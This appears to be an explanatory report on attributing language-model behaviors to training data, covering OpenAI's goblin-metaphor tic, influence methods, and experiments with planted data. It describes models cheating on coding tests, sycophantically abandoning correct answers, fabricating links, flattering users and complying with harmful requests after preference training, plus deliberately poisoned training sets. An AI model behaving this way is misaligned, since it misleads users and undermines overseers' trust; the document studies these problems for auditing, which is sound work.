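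But a warning based on a shared base model would apply to every job in which a model trains on its own runs, and it wouldn't show which trait to test for. Even knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. A log of which model wrote the examples would help even less with insecure code, where the flaws and the lack of a reason for them seem to matter more. An auditor who has already noticed an odd behavior can work backward from it, as OpenAI did with its models' goblin metaphors, or try attribution methods. But somebody first has to notice the behavior, which requires testing the trained model on subjects that the training data don't cover.

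## OpenAI's search for the source of its models' goblin metaphors

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking ChatGPT for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to count those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

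The words appeared in metaphors, and the numbers did not look especially alarming. A few months later, staff and users noticed a much bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked for a cause and found a likely one in the training for "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

### An instruction with its own reward

When a user selected the Nerdy personality, ChatGPT gave the model a system prompt telling it to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The excerpt OpenAI published doesn't mention goblins or any other creature.

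The company also trained its models to follow this prompt. During reinforcement learning, one reward signal was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, and it applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in use. Someone who had read the prompt and knew about the reward would have expected the model to become more playful for users who chose Nerdy and stay the same for everyone else.

### Four comparisons and the records behind them

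OpenAI started with production traffic, meaning responses to real users. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the word was about

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

times as frequent in Nerdy responses as elsewhere. The company could calculate this only because it knew which personality had produced each response. Without that label, it would have seen an overall increase, which might have reflected a fashion for goblins on the internet.

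The prompt alone might have produced the goblins, because it asks for playful language. But PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, citing OpenAI's chart, reports that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Unless somebody rewrote the prompt between those releases, the model itself must have changed.

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. Keeping to the same task matters because a question about a fantasy game might lead to both goblin mentions and high scores. The Nerdy reward stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

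This step required the rollouts, a record of which ones belonged to the same task, and a separate score from each reward. If the archive had held only one combined score per rollout, OpenAI would have had trouble telling which reward gave higher scores to rollouts with goblins.

The reward favored creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no connection with the scores, that share should be roughly half. The figure doesn't measure the size of the preference, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the average difference in score, so it is hard to judge how strongly the reward encouraged these words.

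It is also unclear whether the reward favored the words themselves, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. A developer who had kept the scoring model could easily check this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in a few thousand old responses and scoring them again. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

To find out why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with the prompt and without it. Mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with it. For example (with invented numbers), the rate might go from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.2% without it. The second increase is much smaller in absolute terms, but it applies to nearly all of ChatGPT's traffic. This comparison requires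 samples from many points in training under both conditions, or saved checkpoints that can still produce them.

The production figures differ from the training curves. According to PC Gamer, goblin mentions rose by 737% under a personality called Quirky and by 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two released models responding under other personality prompts, so they need not match curves from a training run. A prompt that asks for a professional tone may well suppress goblin mentions in a model that has become more inclined to produce them. Still, the habit clearly didn't spread evenly across personalities, and OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures.

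Finally, OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Anyone with the dataset can run a word search, but somebody has to read the results to judge which uses are legitimate.

### Rollouts as training data for the next model

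OpenAI describes a feedback loop that starts when reinforcement learning rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded responses contain a particular word. The model then uses that word more often in later rollouts. Developers reuse some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use it.

Fine-tuning can spread the word "goblin" even where no reward favors it. If a developer chooses an example because it explains calculus clearly, the model also learns any mention of goblins in it. If the example no longer includes the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins without that prompt.

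OpenAI doesn't say whether the reused rollouts kept their original prompts, how many of the examples with creature words came from Nerdy training, or how much those examples contributed to the habit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states as fact that the loop spread the goblin metaphors to other modes, but OpenAI wrote only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a tic. To find out whether it did, OpenAI would need a label on each fine-tuning example showing the model that wrote it, the prompt used, and the reward that scored it.

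### GPT-5.5 never had the personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4's responses dropped. GPT-5.5 launched in April without the personality but used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had.

When OpenAI retired the personality, ChatGPT stopped sending its prompt. This helped with GPT-5.4 because that prompt had been causing most of the goblin metaphors, but it didn't change the training data for the next model. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered training data containing them, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained the words, and it may also have trained with the old reward, although OpenAI doesn't say so.

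People outside OpenAI noticed the goblin metaphors too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes a user of OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to agents, who found that GPT-5.5 kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". This evidence is anecdotal, but it shows the habit in a product that had never offered the Nerdy personality.

As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex's instructions never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. The rule appeared twice in the prompt OpenAI posted on GitHub, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people found the rule and discussed it before OpenAI published its explanation. They could tell from the rule that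 the model had a habit OpenAI wanted to suppress, but not where the habit came from.

OpenAI also published a command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from these instructions and starts Codex with the rest. Anyone could use it to compare GPT-5.5 with and without the rule, but no similar command could remove the habit from the weights.

### Why the instruction gave the wrong scope

The Nerdy prompt described when the developer wanted the style to apply. A reward used only in that situation can still affect the model's behavior elsewhere, because every response comes from the same weights. An auditor who trusted the prompt would have tested for odd language only with Nerdy switched on and missed a third of the goblin mentions. After March, that auditor might have concluded there was nothing left to test.

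Some habits do stay tied to the prompt they were trained with. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the goblin case. They told Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to include a goblin in its answers to varied questions. They then fine-tuned models on those answers without that instruction, using a different system prompt for each model.

When Qwen3-4B was trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, which included OpenAI's own rule against mentioning creatures. When the training prompt was the first line of the Nerdy prompt, the model mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. Zhao and colleagues argue that a habit spreads more when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its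 default, and the Nerdy line is further from the default than the generic sentence.

On this evidence, training under the Nerdy prompt wouldn't by itself be expected to spread goblins very far. Earlier training can change that. After fine-tuning on goblin answers with no system prompt, the model mentioned goblins in 46.4% of its answers under various other prompts. A second round, under one specific prompt, raised the rate under the remaining prompts to 68.0%. The same second round on a model without the earlier training produced goblins under the remaining prompts only 0.4% of the time. (All three rates are averages over three choices of the specific prompt.)

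This may be relevant to OpenAI's models, which were already mentioning goblins more often by GPT-5.1. If the habit had entered their default style by then, further Nerdy training could have strengthened it everywhere. Reusing goblin-filled rollouts under ordinary prompts would have a similar effect. Both explanations are speculative because the goblin experiment trained small models on supervised examples that all contained a goblin. OpenAI's models instead learned from a reward that only tended to favor the words.

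Zhao and colleagues did use reinforcement learning in another experiment, and the behavior spread easily. A model learned to cheat on coding tests under a programmer's prompt. It then cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt telling it not to cheat.

Developers can also train a model to keep a behavior within its intended scope. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's responses when it had no system prompt. In the helpful-assistant experiment, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. An auditor could learn more about a behavior's likely scope from a record of such a penalty than from the wording of the instruction, but would still need tests under other prompts to check whether the penalty worked.

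### How far the evidence goes

There is fairly good evidence that the Nerdy reward strengthened the habit. Goblin mentions were concentrated where the reward applied, the reward tended to score responses with them higher, and they rose during the training that used it. But this evidence all comes from OpenAI's own account. Outsiders could see the Codex rule and GPT-5.5's responses, but not the rollouts, the reward scores or the fine-tuning data.

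OpenAI also doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward while keeping everything else the same, so it's unknown how many of the goblin metaphors the reward caused. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), a study of gradient-based tracing, includes this kind of retraining test on a small model.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at about the same time, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, we won't know which change was responsible. The company also says that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and it doesn't explain why the reward came to favor creatures. It does not appear to have published a follow-up by early October 2026.

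Goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because a computer can count the word in billions of responses, sort rollouts by whether they contain it, and search a dataset for it. Even so, OpenAI noticed the increase in November and found the likely cause only after GPT-5.4 had launched. Filtering by word is a reasonable fix for a habit of using a word, though traits survived such filters in the subliminal learning experiments. If a code-review agent gradually stopped checking for leaked keys, no telltale word would appear in its reviews. Investigators would have to work out which rollouts should have included the check before they could compare the scores.

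## Attributing behavior to examples in supervised and preference training

When a behavior has no distinctive word to search for, training-data attribution methods can score each training example by how much it probably contributed to the behavior. A developer can then read the highest-scoring examples, or remove them and retrain to see whether the behavior changes.

### The effect of removing one example

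One way to test how an example affected a model's behavior is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every example in the hypothetical log of 310 code-review runs would take 310 retrainings. Influence functions instead use the finished model to estimate how its behavior would differ without a given example.

Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. If the developer removed example $z$ and retrained, the loss on some output of interest would change by about

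$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{n}\; g_{\text{test}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, g_z.$$

The vector $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, which gives, for each weight, how fast that loss rises as the weight increases. The vector $g_{\text{test}}$ is the same gradient for the output of interest, such as the approval of a change with a leaked key. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves steeply, the other examples keep the weights close to where they are, so removing $z$ has little effect, and the inverse $H^{-1}$ accounts for this. If $\Delta L$ is positive, removing $z$ would make the output less probable, so $z$ supported it.

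The main obstacle is the Hessian, which has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so practical methods only approximate it. The formula also assumes that training settles at a single lowest point, which doesn't happen in large models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable or inaccurate on larger networks. Researchers still use them. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), one team did so to look for the sources of social reasoning in Olmo, a family of models whose training data Ai2 publishes.

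### Gradients at saved checkpoints

A cheaper method, TracIn, follows training as it happened. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step. A step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_z$, which lowers the loss on the output of interest by about $\eta\, g_z \cdot g_{\text{test}}$. TracIn adds up these amounts over saved checkpoints $c$:

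$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_c \eta_c\; g_z^{(c)} \cdot g_{\text{test}}^{(c)}.$$

This invented example has two weights, two checkpoints and a learning rate of 0.1. The output of interest is a careless approval, and its gradient is $(2, 1)$ at checkpoint 1 and $(1, 2)$ at checkpoint 2.

| Training example | Gradient, checkpoint 1 | Dot product | Gradient, checkpoint 2 | Dot product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
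| A: a hurried approval | (1, 1) | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.4 |
| B: a review that catches a key | (−1, 0) | −2 | (0, −1) | −2 | −0.4 |
| C: a short, friendly reply | (1, −2) | 0 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.3 |

For A at checkpoint 1, the dot product is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 3$, which adds $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ to the score. A and C make the careless approval more likely, and B makes it less likely.

If the developer had kept only the final checkpoint, C would score 0.3 and A 0.1, so an auditor would most suspect the wrong example. The training order matters too. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that the sum assumes training uses every example once between checkpoints. If the job used C only once, when the weights were still close to checkpoint 1, C's real effect was about zero.

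An archive that supports this calculation therefore needs the examples, intermediate checkpoints, learning rates and training order. The gradients must be computed on the edited copy of each example, with the same loss weights as in training.

Even with a complete archive, the score is approximate. The derivation assumes one example per step and no momentum, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Li and colleagues found that shorter responses tend to have larger gradients, which can inflate their dot products. In the code-review case, the friendly replies are short and the recorded reviews are long, so the replies could get high scores just because they are shorter.

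### A harmful behavior traced to mislabeled pairs

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied this stage in OLMo 2 7B, which Ai2 had trained on 378,341 pairs. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them.

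After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It still refused the same requests without the instruction, so an ordinary safety test could easily miss the problem. Xiao and Aranguri found it without looking for it specifically, by grouping real users' prompts and training pairs that had similar effects on the model's internal activations and then reading the groups.

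The method ranks training pairs by comparing them with a probe built from 150 prompts that triggered the behavior. For each prompt, it runs the harmful and the harmless response through the checkpoint from before DPO and takes the difference between their average activations at one layer. The probe is the average of these differences. Each training pair has a similar vector, the activations for its chosen response minus those for its rejected response, and the pair ranks high if this vector points in nearly the same direction as the probe. The method needs no gradients or checkpoints from the middle of training.

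Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their chosen and rejected labels, and repeated the DPO training each time. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on 120 test prompts. Training on the unmodified data resulted in 7.6%.

| How they ranked the pairs | Removed 3,000 | Removed 12,000 | Removed 30,000 | Swapped 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
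| gradient similarity (LESS) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| probe | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| a language model's toxicity ratings | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut them by 78%. Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate of harmful responses, to 5.0%, so the choice of pairs explains only part of the drop from swapping. Swapping also lowered scores on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, while removing pairs left them roughly unchanged.

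In many of the top-ranked pairs, the user asked for something harmful, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. The cause was therefore visible in the text, at least to a reader who knew to look for harmful answers. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, a language model that rated the responses for toxicity did better than the probe. The probe did better in larger removals and cost less. Ranking the whole dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the ratings.

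A record of which model wrote each response was also useful. A few of the 20 models wrote a disproportionate share of the suspicious responses. When Xiao and Aranguri removed all pairs from the four most over-represented models, the rate fell to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the ranking method.

### Predicting changes before training

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to find such problems before preference training begins, using Dolci, the preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs behind Olmo 3. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable topic or style. The method groups the pairs by topic and checks whether each group of features appears more in the chosen or the rejected responses. If refusals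 to a certain kind of request appear mostly in the rejected responses, the method predicts that the model will refuse such requests less often after DPO.

The predicted and observed changes in features agreed closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). Predictions for narrow groups of prompts were less accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.58. Both comparisons used prompts from Dolci, so they don't show how well the method predicts behavior on unfamiliar requests. The validation experiments used Llama-3.1-8B trained on Olmo's data, although Ai2 (2026) describes the feature changes as changes in Olmo.

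DPO improved the model's general performance but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially when the user presented them as fiction. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of this known regression to pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one didn't. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, DPO on the corrected data improved performance by a similar amount without the loss of safety.

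The model had also learned to add web links, almost all of them made up, to answers on sensitive topics, and to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Goodfire could trace both habits to groups of training pairs, but its corrections only partly reduced them. Goodfire sells the software that does this tracing and correcting, so its willingness to report the failures is somewhat reassuring.

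Bhalla and colleagues also added mentions of goblins to the responses to 5% of prompts, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test questions. All four of their corrections substantially reduced these mentions. Since they already knew what they had added, the experiment tested the corrections more than the search for what to correct.

### Planted examples and small retraining tests

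Researchers can also test attribution scores by planting bad examples in the training data and checking whether the scores identify them. Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones, fine-tuned three models on the mixture, and ranked the examples by their similarity to a harmful output. Their method, representation-gradient tracing, combines the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to that state at the start of the response. Planted examples made up 98% to 100% of the 100 top-ranked examples, compared with 11% to 27% for TracIn.

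The retraining check compared models trained with and without the planted data. Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 100% of test requests when trained with the planted data and to 0.5% when trained without it. This shows that the planted examples, as a group, caused the behavior. The method's 250 top-ranked examples included nearly all of the planted ones, so removing those 250 would probably have had a similar effect. But the planted examples also differed from the rest in content, so a method that only detected harmful content could have found them without measuring their influence.

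Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to show what each example changes inside the model. They fitted a simple formula that predicts refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 75 internal features, then calculated how one training step on each of 200 examples would alter the formula. Some examples mainly affected features they weren't meant to affect, and retraining without these improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the formula was right 69.6% of the time, only slightly better than the 68.0% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome.

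### Sycophancy without a small set of responsible examples

All of these methods work best when a limited set of examples is responsible for a behavior, but sometimes there may be no such set. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They put 1,000 factual questions to Olmo 3 7B and challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to claims that a textbook disagreed. The model gave up a correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

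A search of the Dolci pairs found nothing that obviously taught this behavior. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in wrongly. Chosen responses agreed with the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When exactly one response in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues then applied Xiao and Aranguri's probe to sycophancy. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs, nearly a quarter of the dataset, did not reduce it. They also tried to select the 25,000 pairs that should teach sycophancy most strongly. Depending on the training settings, training on those pairs increased sycophancy by less than 3 points, or not at all, compared with training on 25,000 random pairs.

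A filter could also fail because the probe ranked the pairs badly. Blank and colleagues also report that about 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, though a random sample would contain its share of any special examples. Still, the failed removal, the failed selection and the lack of visible examples together make it unlikely that the effect came from a small set of examples.

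A likely cause was the choice of models that wrote the responses. For half of Dolci, Qwen3-32B had written every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model is 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user. A model trained on these pairs gave in 35% of the time, and swapping all the chosen and rejected labels reduced this to 0.6%. Across training runs with 15 other pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models tend to be more capable as well as more sycophantic, so other differences between the teachers may contribute. Still, as with subliminal learning, a log of which models generated the data would help an auditor more than the text itself.

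Other research disagrees about how much the preference stage matters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models after each training stage and found that much of their sycophancy came from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and that DPO often added little. The data may explain the difference, because Blank and colleagues themselves saw sycophancy decrease slightly after DPO in Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a different procedure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also finds that the pressure to agree varies with the subject and the dataset. Goodfire's physics example came from Dolci too, so the same dataset can contain a local source for one kind of flattery and a diffuse source for another.

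### Resemblance, correlation and cause

The model's remark about "no security concerns" resembles the skill document's ready-made comment, but this resemblance is useful mainly for deciding what to test, because similar training text may have had no effect. *Watch the Weights* (2025) found political content in roughly 2% to 4% of sampled Olmo training examples, but none of the weight changes its method detected corresponded to politics.

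Correlation means that the behavior and some property of the data vary together. Goodfire's feature predictions and the relationship between teachers' and students' sycophancy are correlational evidence. Such evidence is stronger than resemblance, but something else may explain both the behavior and the property. Influence functions and TracIn are meant to estimate causal effects, though they depend on approximations that may fail in a large model.

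A retraining test shows that examples caused a behavior only if changing them alters the behavior more than a random change of the same size to the data does. Xiao and Aranguri's 30,000 pairs passed this test. Their result applies to the set as a whole, and many individual pairs may have contributed nothing. Their error margins cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The three runs with random removals ended between 6.7% and 8.2%, so a difference of about one percentage point could be chance.

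### Which trained skills have a concentrated source

A trained skill is most likely to have a concentrated source if it includes a behavior that the model wouldn't otherwise show and that appears in few examples. The code-review skill, for example, sorts findings under four headings. If those headings appear only in the 310 code-review runs, removing all 310 from the training data should stop the model from using them. Removing any single run would probably change nothing, because the other 309 contain the same headings. An influence score for one example can therefore be close to zero even when the group is essential.

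General habits are harder to trace to particular examples. Reading files before changing them, for instance, probably appears in almost every recording, and the base model may do it anyway. SkillCore's gains on skills missing from its training set probably came from such habits. A behavior can also come from a contrast between two models, as with sycophancy. Such contrasts may matter less for skills trained on demonstrations, since fine-tuning Olmo on the chosen responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

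The failure to catch a leaked key could come from a few hurried approvals in the training data, a concentrated source that an auditor could find and remove. It could also come from thousands of friendly replies that each made the model slightly more inclined to finish quickly, in which case removing a small number of examples would not help.

The developer can test the second round of fine-tuning as a whole without retraining, because checkpoint B was saved just before it. If B catches the planted keys and the later checkpoint misses them, the second round caused the failure. To find out whether the friendly replies in particular were responsible, the developer would have to fine-tune B again on the same amount of unrelated data, since any further training might have had the same effect.

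## Tracing a behavior to rollouts in reinforcement learning

Supervised and preference training usually start from a finished dataset, so a developer can remove some examples and train again on the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples during training. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* tests whether attribution methods still work there. Its author, Amit Nautiyal, an independent researcher, planted a behavior with a known cause in a small model and checked whether the methods could find the rollouts responsible. They mostly couldn't, and several apparent successes had other explanations. The test software, BehaviorTrace, is public.

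### Each rollout affects later ones

Suppose a code-review agent approves a change at training step 10 without checking for leaked keys, and gets a high reward. The reward makes this habit more common in later rollouts, as in OpenAI's account of the goblin metaphors. By step 500 the archive holds hundreds of approvals made without the check, many of which would not exist without the early ones. Removing an approval from the archive doesn't show what the agent would have written instead.

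Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, put this into a formula. In each round of training, the model generates a batch of rollouts and then trains on them. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference that removing one early rollout makes to the weights at the start of round $t$. If each round makes a single update, the difference one round later is approximately

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (A_t + B_t)\,\Delta_t.$$

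The matrix $A_t$ describes how the difference carries over when the model trains on the same later rollouts. $B_t$ adds the effect of generating different rollouts, since a slightly different model would have written different text. With a fixed dataset, $B_t$ is zero. TracIn, which compares gradients at saved checkpoints, measures only the immediate effect of the update that used the rollout, so it leaves out both matrices.

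Helpful rollouts are also harder to define. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning has no fixed validation set, and that a rollout's usefulness depends on the model at the time. For example, a rollout that taught the agent something at step 10 may teach it nothing at step 500.

### A planted word with a known cause

Nautiyal used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The planted behavior was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT".

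Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does occasionally, and a model is very unlikely to write QZXBT unprompted. The experiment therefore began with a supervised warm-up of 200 steps on 10 examples, followed by 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each GRPO step used four prompts with four rollouts each, or about 16,000 rollouts in all. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for an 8-point bonus for containing QZXBT. An attribution method should pick out the rollouts that received the bonus.

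Nautiyal ran the experiment with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. On 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz", the finished models wrote QZXBT 100%, 40% and 70% of the time. Only the seeds differed, so an auditor could not have used a log of the training settings to tell how strong the behavior was.

To check that the bonus rollouts mattered, Nautiyal relied on retraining in an earlier, closely matched setup, where the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the bonus rollouts lowered the rate of QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds, or seven, three and six answers out of 20 test prompts. Removing an equal number of random other rollouts did not change the rate on any seed. A drop of three answers would be weak evidence alone, but the rate fell on all three seeds and the random removals had no effect.

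On the first seed, the model still wrote QZXBT about 65% of the time without the bonus rollouts, which suggests that most of the behavior came from the warm-up. The earlier runs also predate the checks that Nautiyal used to catch faulty runs. The removal test is still good evidence that the bonus rollouts, as a group, strengthened the behavior, though it comes from a slightly different experiment.

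### Ranking training steps by gradient size

The first attribution test stored one gradient per training step. Targeted methods find gradients that point in a similar direction to a target gradient, here the gradient for producing QZXBT. As a control, Nautiyal ranked the steps by gradient size alone.

Each method selected as many rollouts as had received the bonus, about 1,500 on the first seed. The table shows the percentage of each method's selections that were correct. GAS is a version of TracIn that ignores gradient size. TRAK is another gradient method, used here in simplified form.

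| Ranking | All steps, seeds 0 / 1 / 2 | First 200 steps only, seeds 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GAS | 40.4 / 38.3 / 42.1 | 47.3 / 45.1 / 46.0 |
| TRAK-style | 39.9 / 38.4 / 41.5 | 48.2 / 45.8 / 44.1 |
| TracIn | 40.2 / 39.2 / 41.3 | 47.2 / 45.2 / 45.2 |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2 / 39.6 / 38.5 | 46.6 / 46.5 / 45.0 |
| Chance | 9.4 / 9.4 / 8.6 | 47.2 / 46.8 / 43.2 |

Over the whole run, the targeted methods reached more than four times chance. Gradient size alone reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. Within the first 200 steps, all of them were close to chance.

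Ranking steps by gradient size works so well because of how GRPO scores rollouts. As in SKILL0, a group of rollouts with equal rewards doesn't change the weights. The bonus made rewards within a group differ. Suppose two of four otherwise equal rollouts get the 8 points. The mean and standard deviation are both 4, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the step has a sizable gradient. Once the bonus ended, rewards within a group differed less often and many gradients shrank to zero. Ranking by size therefore mostly separates the steps that trained the model from those that didn't. An auditor could have found the same steps by checking when the bonus was active.

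The example also suggests a weakness in the answer key. Many rollouts that it counts as correct probably taught the model little about the word QZXBT. On the first seed, about 47% of early rollouts received the bonus although only half were eligible, so nearly all early rollouts must have contained the word. When all four rollouts in a group contain it, the two with the bonus make the word more probable and the two without make it less probable by a similar amount.

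Even a perfect method could not have done well here, because all 16 rollouts in a step shared one stored gradient. Knowing exactly which steps had the most bonuses would have led to a score of 55% to 58% correct, about 11 points above chance on the first two seeds and 12 on the third.

Jia and colleagues describe another way gradient size can mislead. Their filter scores each rollout by the average dot product of its gradient with every gradient in the batch, including its own. Suppose a rollout's gradient has a squared length of 9, and its dot products with the three other gradients add up to −8. The average is $(9 - 8)/4 = 0.25$, so the filter keeps the rollout even though its gradient points against the rest of the batch overall. Without the rollout's own gradient, the average is about −2.7, and the filter drops the rollout. Excluding each rollout's own gradient from its score improved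 training in most of their experiments.

### Ranking individual rollouts

To distinguish rollouts within a step, Nautiyal computed a gradient for each one at the step-100 checkpoint. The test used pairs of rollouts for the same prompt, one with QZXBT and one without. It measured how often a method ranked the rollout with QZXBT higher, where guessing would give 0.5.

Another control used fluency, the average log-probability the model gives to a response's tokens. On the third seed, ranking by fluency scored 0.724, ranking by gradient size scored 0.721, and the targeted methods scored 0.669 and 0.652. Fluency also matched or beat the gradient methods on the other two seeds. By step 100, the model wrote QZXBT in 82% to 93% of its responses, so responses without the word tended to have a low probability. A method that only detected typical responses would therefore have appeared to find the behavior.

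Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict and used a cleaner target, the gradient for a sentence containing QZXBT minus the gradient for the same sentence with a neutral word instead. The table gives the new scores, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
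| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

Seed 1 alone would have supported the conclusion that direction finds the behavior and size doesn't, and seed 0 alone would have supported the opposite. No seed met the standard for success that Nautiyal had set before the experiment, which required direction to clearly beat both chance and gradient size.

Repeating the test on the same checkpoint also changed the conclusion. With newly generated rollouts from the seed-1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is compatible with chance. The confidence interval around 0.624 didn't show that this could happen because it covers only variation among the rollouts in one sample. An auditor who receives a single attribution score, even with a narrow interval, can't tell whether a second sample would lead to the same conclusion.

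### Looking only at the planted word

On all three seeds, when Nautiyal looked only at the gradient for the tokens of the planted word, QZXBT, instead of the whole response, it pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from QZXBT in the model's real responses. The cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction. In a whole response, the planted word's few tokens have little effect on the total gradient.

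The results depended on building the target from real responses. A target with QZXBT placed artificially at the start of a reply gave similarities of −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. A developer who wrote an example sentence and searched for rollouts with similar gradients could therefore be misled.

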